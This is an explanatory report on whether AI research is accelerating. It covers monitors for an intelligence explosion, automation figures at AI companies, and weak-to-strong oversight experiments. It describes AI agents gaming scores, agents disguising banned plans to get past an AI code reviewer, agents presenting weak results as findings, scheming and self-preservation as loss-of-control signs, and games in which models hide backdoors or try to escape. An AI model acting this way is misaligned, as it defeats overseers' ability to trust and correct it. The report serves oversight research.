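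Extrapolation has failed in this way before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, who cite this example, note that the population was still finite a month before that date.

### How soon someone could recognize an explosion

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon someone could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. In their model, software improves through separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea improves the software by the same percentage and shortens the average wait for the next one. The strength of this feedback is taken from Chan and colleagues and makes research about 31% faster each time software quality doubles. A monitor records when the ideas arrive and decides whether they are arriving faster over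 time, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

| Improvement from each idea | When the model reaches infinity (90% range, months) | Ideas needed to decide | Average months until the decision | Speed of research by then | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 |
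| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 |

The monitor can recognize the acceleration while most of the time still remains if progress consists of many small improvements, but only very late if it comes in a few large ones. If each improvement is a doubling, research is already 11 times as fast by the time the monitor recognizes the acceleration, and only about seven weeks are left. The useful warning could be even shorter, because the last column counts the time until the model reaches infinity, and AI could become dangerous well before then.

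Watching the process for longer would not make the date much easier to predict. With doublings, there is always a 90% chance that the remaining time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time. To have a 95% chance of being ready, a response that takes a year would therefore have to start while software takes at least 5.6 months to double. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even starting then would be too late for a 95% chance.

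Uncertainty about r makes the date even harder to predict. When Li and colleagues allowed for a wide range of values, the median wait in the cases that did explode was about 17 months, but there was a 15% chance of waiting more than five years.

The monitor in this model has advantages that nobody would have in reality. It knows exactly how fast ideas arrived before the acceleration and how strong the acceleration would be, and the acceleration starts with the first idea it records. It also tests only once, and repeating the test after every idea would raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a monitor who didn't know the earlier pace would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. With 1% improvements, that would leave about seven and a half months instead of ten. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed amount of data would be enough.

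The monitor also detects every useful idea as soon as it arrives. Useful ideas are harder to count in real research, because a count of manuscripts or experiments includes work that turns out to be wrong and work that never improves an AI system. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

The model may be too pessimistic in other ways, because a real monitor could also look at computing budgets, staff and the AI systems themselves. The figures depend heavily on the size of each idea, which nobody has measured, and on feedback estimates that include the doubtful λ of 1.40. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations rather than forecasts. The table is stronger evidence that large, infrequent improvements would leave little warning than evidence for any particular number of months.

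### A race between capability and oversight

In a separate model without randomness, Li and colleagues divide AI labour between capability research and oversight research. Each kind of research has its own λ, which measures how much extra labour helps, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For capability research, λ minus β is 0.39. As capability approaches infinity, oversight falls further and further behind if its λ minus β is smaller than that, and pulls ahead if it is larger.

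Suppose extra labour helps oversight as much as it helps capability, but β is 1.2 for oversight and 1.01 for capability. Oversight then eventually falls behind whether it gets a tenth of the labour or nine tenths. The share of labour changes the eventual ratio of oversight to capability only if the two differences are exactly equal.

Devoting labour to safety can still be useful, because the result is about the approach to infinity and people need control before that. In the same model, if half the AI labour went to oversight from the start, capability would reach infinity in about 44 months instead of about 17. A share that grew with capability could prevent the singularity altogether, but it would have to reach about 47% when software was ten times better and 85% when it was a thousand times better. Even then, slower progress doesn't guarantee adequate oversight. Li and colleagues give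 an example in which almost all the labour eventually goes to oversight and capability grows only exponentially, but oversight still falls ever further behind.

Nobody has measured λ or β for oversight research. The model also reduces oversight to a single number and assumes that more AI labour always improves it, which would be false if the AI systems doing the work were scheming.

### Possible signs that it has begun

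*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track the automation of AI research. Ten of them could help people notice the start of an intelligence explosion.

| Indicator | Who can observe it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Companies, and outsiders once they have access to the model | Tests leave out much of the untidy work of real research |
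| Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | Companies and outside researchers | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Companies, with rough estimates by outsiders | Larger training runs can look like better research |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Companies | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| AI's part in major decisions | Companies | Staff may play it down |
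| How researchers spend their time | Companies | A change in company priorities can look like automation |
| Number of researchers | Companies, and outsiders through sites such as LinkedIn | It may keep rising until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Share of computing power used by internal AI agents | Companies, with rough estimates by outsiders | More efficient agents need less computing power for the same work |
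| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Companies | Staff may approve everything, or make exceptions to the rules |

The other four are more useful for judging oversight. Companies can count faults in AI-generated work and AI attempts to subvert research, but both counts leave out whatever nobody catches. Companies can also tell an AI to sabotage an experiment and see whether their monitors notice, though this doesn't show whether the AI would try sabotage unprompted. Misalignment tests, which outsiders can run too, may understate misalignment if models recognize that they're being tested.

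Companies hold most of this information, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws don't fully cover it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest confidential reports to governments and checks by independent organizations.

Even accurate figures could arrive too late, since many record automation that has already happened. A small increase in automation could also speed up research greatly, because the tasks that people still do limit its pace. If nothing can make up for a delay in those tasks, going from 95% to 99% automation raises the limit from 20 times the human pace to 100 times. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that nobody has said what value of these metrics would mean that automation had gone too far.

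The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a different kind of warning system, based on how intelligence agencies watch for an attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- pursuit of goals that only looked right in training
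- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

Developers are best placed to see all seven, though users and outside testers can detect some of them. Most are signs that control is failing and are of little use for judging the speed of research. They can mislead in both directions, because a system that deceives people successfully leaves no evidence of it, and an ordinary error can look like deception.

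Only the last indicator directly concerns the start of an explosion, because it includes recursive self-improvement. The signs would be unlogged changes to a model, unexpected retraining or unexplained changes in its parameters. But none of these signs would appear if a company had an AI build its own successors and logged every step.

The institute's scale runs from level 0, with no indications, to level 5, where people's means of control have broken down. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, so an explosion inside a company could begin while the official level was still low. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detecting a problem and having to contain it.

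### Acting before there is proof

Whether people get timely warning depends partly on how large the improvements are, which nobody can choose, and partly on who sees the data. Someone who sees only a summary of a company's record, such as the dates of its model releases, can't make a reliable judgment sooner than someone with the full record. Tolerating more false alarms would help only a little. With 1% improvements, accepting a false alarm one time in four, while still missing only one explosion in twenty, would allow a decision about a month sooner.

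Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. These reports could mislead, because a company has several feedback loops and a shorter loop may bring smaller gains. But they would give people a reason to act without having to prove that an explosion had begun.

AI companies could compare the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and its successor, with the time they need to test a system, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If this takes three months and a new generation arrives every six, they can act on what they learn about each system before its successor is ready. Once the generation time falls below three months, each successor will arrive before they can act on what they learned about the previous system. Companies can estimate both times now and commit to slowing down before the generation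 time becomes shorter than the time they need to respond.

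## Measurements of how much AI research AI systems now do

How far the generation time can fall depends on how much of the research AI systems can do without waiting for people. Researchers can measure this either by giving AI systems a research task and scoring the result, or by checking a company's records to see who did the work. Tests are easier to repeat, but most use tasks with a clear right answer. Records cover real research, but the companies decide what to count and publish. A company can use a high figure to help sell its models, or a low one to argue that its safety rules don't yet require anything more.

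### The length of task an AI system can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known test result. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI systems attempt them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a system's horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. According to figures Anthropic quotes, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of twelve hours. The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four.

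A system with a twelve-hour time horizon fails about half of the twelve-hour jobs it attempts, so nobody could rely on it to do one. If a project needed ten such jobs in a row, the system would complete all ten about one time in a thousand. Somebody has to find and fix the failures, and the time horizon doesn't include that work.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). When it tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. With so few tasks of that length, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks METR's chart may soon be obsolete, and notes that its tasks are well defined and easy to check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects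 to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Other tests have also become too easy to measure much further progress. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The best systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

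### Two tests at Anthropic

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

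Speed-ups multiply, so this result is a smaller lead over people than the thirteenfold one it appears to be. Three fourfold gains in a row would make the code 64 times as fast, so Mythos Preview found the equivalent of a little less than three. If each gain took a person four to eight hours, the whole improvement would take roughly 11 to 23 hours, or more if the later gains were harder to find. The result is still remarkable because the model can run in thousands of copies.

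Anthropic designed and ran the task and sells the models, but it also warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code that trains leading models. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence because every model started with the same code.

The other test is meant to measure judgement. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's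 best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

The researcher is known to have chosen badly at these moments, so almost any sensible suggestion has a good chance of winning. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If all research decisions were like those in one group or the other, over two thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours for Mythos Preview to beat the researcher more than half the time.

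The second group also served as a check on the judge, which was itself Claude. If it had simply preferred Claude's suggestions, it would have chosen more of them in that group. The improvement between models is probably real, but with 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

### Trying to write two unpublished papers

A research project involves a long series of decisions, and a next-step test covers only one at a time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and the paper's original authors graded its answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't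 look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. In 2025, a system called The AI Scientist-v2 wrote and submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

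Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they made up themselves, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They stopped with hours left and more than half their model budget unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

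Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world slowly, so the result suits their view. The researchers released the reviews and most of the other material, so other experts can judge whether the papers were that bad. A second attempt at one paper, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. But both models are now out of date, and the agents had six days for questions that took the authors months.

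Two similar tests date from October 2026. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, write follow-ups to scientists' papers, and the scientists grade them without knowing which model wrote which. The designers can turn the scientists' criticisms into a marking scheme, which would let the test cover far more than two papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also had agents choose their own questions. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read the five resulting papers and judged most of them to be at workshop level. They gave the papers high marks for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and lower ones for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of 20 reviews, they said the study's design made its main answer partly predictable in advance.

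### Is research judgement just another skill?

Research taste is the sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic suggests that AI systems might acquire it, as they did other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. It also says that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce research taste, but argues that even if they can't, a few people with good taste could direct a great deal of automated work. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models were sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

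Kirgis and colleagues think that scored tasks leave out the part of research where someone chooses which hypotheses to consider and decides what evidence would settle a question. An agent can improve a score step by step, as agents did when they beat human researchers on the scored alignment problem, but it has no score to guide these choices.

The results are compatible, because a system can make good individual decisions and still do a project badly. If an agent chose well 98% of the time and never reversed a bad choice, only about 36% of its fifty-decision projects would be free of mistakes. People make mistakes at least as often, but they notice and correct them. Both papers were rejected because the agents failed to do this. That weakness might disappear quickly, since developers can train agents to abandon failing approaches whenever they can tell afterwards that an approach was failing.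 The agents' AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the authors later criticised. If judgement improves mainly through this kind of training, the rejections are evidence only about last summer's models. If it depends on problems whose right answers aren't known until years later, progress will be slower. Better evidence for that would be newer models failing for the same reasons in a repeat of the shadow evaluations.

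### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures from inside AI companies.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | How the company got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic traces lines in its main codebase to Claude |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | Counts lines |
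| Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks that succeed | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model judges each session |
| Anthropic's research and development work done with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | OpenAI estimates success on tasks its researchers hand over |
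| Agent working time at OpenAI per day of human work | Less than one day before June 2026 | 3.1 days, mid-August 2026 | OpenAI adds up the agents' running time |

The share of merged code credited to Claude probably isn't inflated. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other programs generated. But this share only measures who typed the code. An engineer may still have decided what the code should do, rejected earlier versions and found bugs.

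The rise from 1% to 26% is closer to what matters for control, because it measures how far people have withdrawn from the details. It is also the easiest figure to misread. It doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research by itself, since people still choose the goals. The figure also depends on what counts as high-level supervision and on whether a routine repair counts as much as an important experiment.

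OpenAI's 46% has a different weakness, because it covers only the tasks that researchers delegate (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). People delegate work that they expect an agent to manage, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research. But as the agents improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. The doubling since March could therefore understate how much the agents have improved.

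The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Checking a training run mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, while changing the code that serves a model to millions of users requires knowing how the change will affect many connected parts. If progress needs both kinds of work, making agents better only at checking training runs will soon stop helping much.

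Some of the most striking figures measure the inputs to research rather than its results. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 by the November report, and the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. Totals of agent working time include unproductive work, so an agent that makes no progress for eight hours still adds a full working day. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person than ever, but the company has more computing power than it did in 2025 and can't say how much of the increase is due to agents.

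In autumn 2025, OpenAI promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced, from its own measurements, that it had one. In July 2026, it had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this contribution in the model's 81-page safety document.

Google, which owns DeepMind, has disclosed much less. It took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which companies shared private information and then approved what METR could publish. Chan and colleagues quote Google's statement in the report that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. This could be true of a company where AI only makes small suggestions, such as function names, or of one where it runs the experiments.

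### Why code and self-rated speed overstate progress

An eightfold increase in code overstates the increase in research, because code is only part of the job, AI systems may use more lines to do the same thing, and people ask for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them without Claude, so they should not be counted as four years of research.

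The figure still has some value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. If coding accounts for half of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, then in a common economic formula, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding accounts for a third, output doubles. Output also doubles if coding accounts for half but the new code is twice as wordy. If half of that new code is also for things that hardly matter, output is multiplied by only about 1.4.

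Surveys can overstate how much AI helps researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its own survey, METR (2026) tried to separate how much faster people finish tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes. Someone who does ten extra jobs because AI makes them easy will report a large gain in speed, even though those jobs weren't worth doing before.

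People also misjudge their own speed. A METR trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools. METR began a larger trial that August, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A controlled trial needs people to do some of their work without AI, and the programmers who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. We can infer little about today's agents from the early 2025 result, and controlled trials, the best way to get a newer one, are becoming harder to run.

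In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers.

Even an accurate measure of staff productivity would not show how fast AI is progressing, because experiments also need chips. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger than they were for overall progress to double. Redwood Research finds this very hard to believe in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood guesses that progress would double once AI made research labour about five times as fast. If that guess were right and staff had really become four times as productive, which Redwood doubts, Anthropic would already have been close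 to doubling its pace of progress in March.

### People as the slowest step

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once AI was writing most of the code. Suppose a change once took an engineer four hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing time to zero, the same five hours of human time allow five changes instead of one. Fitting in eight changes would leave only about 37 minutes for each review. As the number of changes grows further, either people review each one less closely or someone else does the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

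A similar calculation shows how much time agents save at OpenAI's 46% success rate. If a three-hour task takes half an hour to check and a person has to redo every failure from scratch, handing over the task saves about 6% of the person's time at a 23% success rate and about 29% at 46%. But if a proper check takes an hour and a half, handing over the task wastes time even at 46%. The value of the agents therefore depends as much on how quickly people can check their work as on how often they succeed, and a researcher in a hurry can always make the savings look larger by checking less.

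Code is relatively easy to review because people can run it, but research results take longer. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took an expert days, about as long as the agent took to write the paper. At that rate, a company with a hundred such agents would need a hundred such experts, or AI reviewers. AI reviewers can be useful, but their scores depend on the model and the material it is given. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the reviewer that worked alongside the agents gave the papers full marks for how easily a reader could verify them. Outside reviewers, who had only the finished papers, gave 4.3 and 2.8 out of 5.

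Another bottleneck comes earlier in the work. Anthropic's staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Choosing among them is the task that AI systems have been slowest to take over.

### An outside measurement at Anthropic

The most useful recent evidence combines both methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal records to measure how fast its models are improving. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team reviewed data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned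 down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

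METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which means AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6 times. METR also found that AI can't yet independently make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". A large speed-up has therefore arrived well before full automation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

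The result surprised some people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. From the released models alone, outsiders could reasonably have seen a steady pace with one big jump, at Mythos.

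Readers can't check the central conclusion and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help competitors, which is a legitimate reason, but METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes such redactions.

Anthropic also uses these measurements to determine when its own safety rules apply. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might exceed 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.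 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has since reached what its rules call "dramatic acceleration".

This measurement's uncertainty range, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show when a company passes a threshold near 2. A rule could instead apply once a company can no longer show that it is safely below the threshold. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check halfway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

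## Experiments on supervising stronger AI systems and on what successors inherit

People who rely on automated research will have to supervise systems that are better at the work than they are. Researchers can already study a small version of this problem by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one in place of people. They can also study what one AI system passes on to another when it writes the other's training data or works alongside it.

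### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the standard design at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. A much larger model then learned the task from those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find the best score it could reach, called the ceiling. Their measure is

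performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

When GPT-4 was trained on a set of language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for keeping its confident answers where they differed from the weaker model's. This is possible because a strong model has already learned most of what it needs, and the weaker model's labels only have to show it which task to do.

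The method worked much less well on predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, the task closest to real supervision, where the student usually recovered only about 10%. On chess puzzles, the weakest teachers were almost useless to strong students, though going through models of intermediate size helped. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in image recognition, too, the share recovered falls steadily as the gap between teacher and student widens. When the gap was wide, students in the OpenAI study also began to learn their teacher's mistakes. Their accuracy often rose and then fell, and finding the best moment to stop training required the correct answers.

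Burns and colleagues mention two reasons why supervising a superhuman system may be harder than this. Such a system will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to reproduce human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 has had little practice at imitating small models. Superhuman abilities may also be harder to draw out than GPT-4's, because the text GPT-4 learned from contains plenty of human-level work but few examples of superhuman work. A more important difference for control is that GPT-4 was not trying to mislead its teacher. The score is an average over many answers, so a scheming system could score very well and still give a false answer when it mattered.

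### AI agents take over the problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents (Lermen incorrectly writes that there were thousands). The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days they had recovered 97%, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

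The comparison favours the agents, because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two only adjusted existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, so part of the 97% may reflect what they learned about the test. Results on other tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse.

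The result did not carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was one that had recovered 78% in the small-model experiment. A single failed trial is weak evidence either way, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's own judgements.

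The scoring is a more serious limitation. Someone has to know the correct answers to calculate the share recovered, and the agents used that score to choose among their attempts. People supervising a superhuman system would often not have those answers. They could use a method that agents had found on easier problems, but they would have to trust it to work on harder ones, and the drop from 94% in mathematics to 47% in coding shows how much a method's results can vary. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

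People chose the problem and how to score the results, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The agents were also far more capable than either of the models they were training, whereas an AI designing a successor better than itself would be less capable than the model it was creating.

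### An AI helps to align a stronger model

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), comes closer to that situation. It had agents reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But each human idea got only one attempt, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150.

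In the most relevant trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. According to the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the early model then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which went through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72%.

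Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to an AI training its successor, and the result is encouraging. But people chose the faults and the audit, and the early model had already had some alignment training. The 65% is based on the same kind of audit score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do next. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half of what one doubling of software efficiency adds.

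The agents' methods also made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check was too coarse to reject those methods.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating in 1,601 runs and found it in 39. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer that approved their code. None of the winning methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

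### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

During an intelligence explosion, the gap between overseers and the systems they check could become much larger than two points. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied wider gaps in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. Models of different abilities played both parts. The researchers rated each model's skill in each part and fitted curves to show how that skill rises with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

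| Game | What the opponent does | What the overseer does | Who gains more from extra ability | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | Works out who the killer is and votes that player out | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues one side of a question against another debater | Judges which side is correct | Overseer | 51.7% |
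| Backdoor Code | Hides a malfunction in a working program | Inspects the program for anything suspicious | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent the escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

On this scale, as in chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The result for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, oversight would fail roughly nine times in ten, and more often if the gap were wider.

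The curves are more encouraging than these percentages. In every game except Backdoor Code, extra ability helped overseers more than opponents, so oversight should get easier if both improve and the gap between them stays the same. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked but no better at hiding them. These results are a good reason to use overseers that are only a little weaker than the systems they check.

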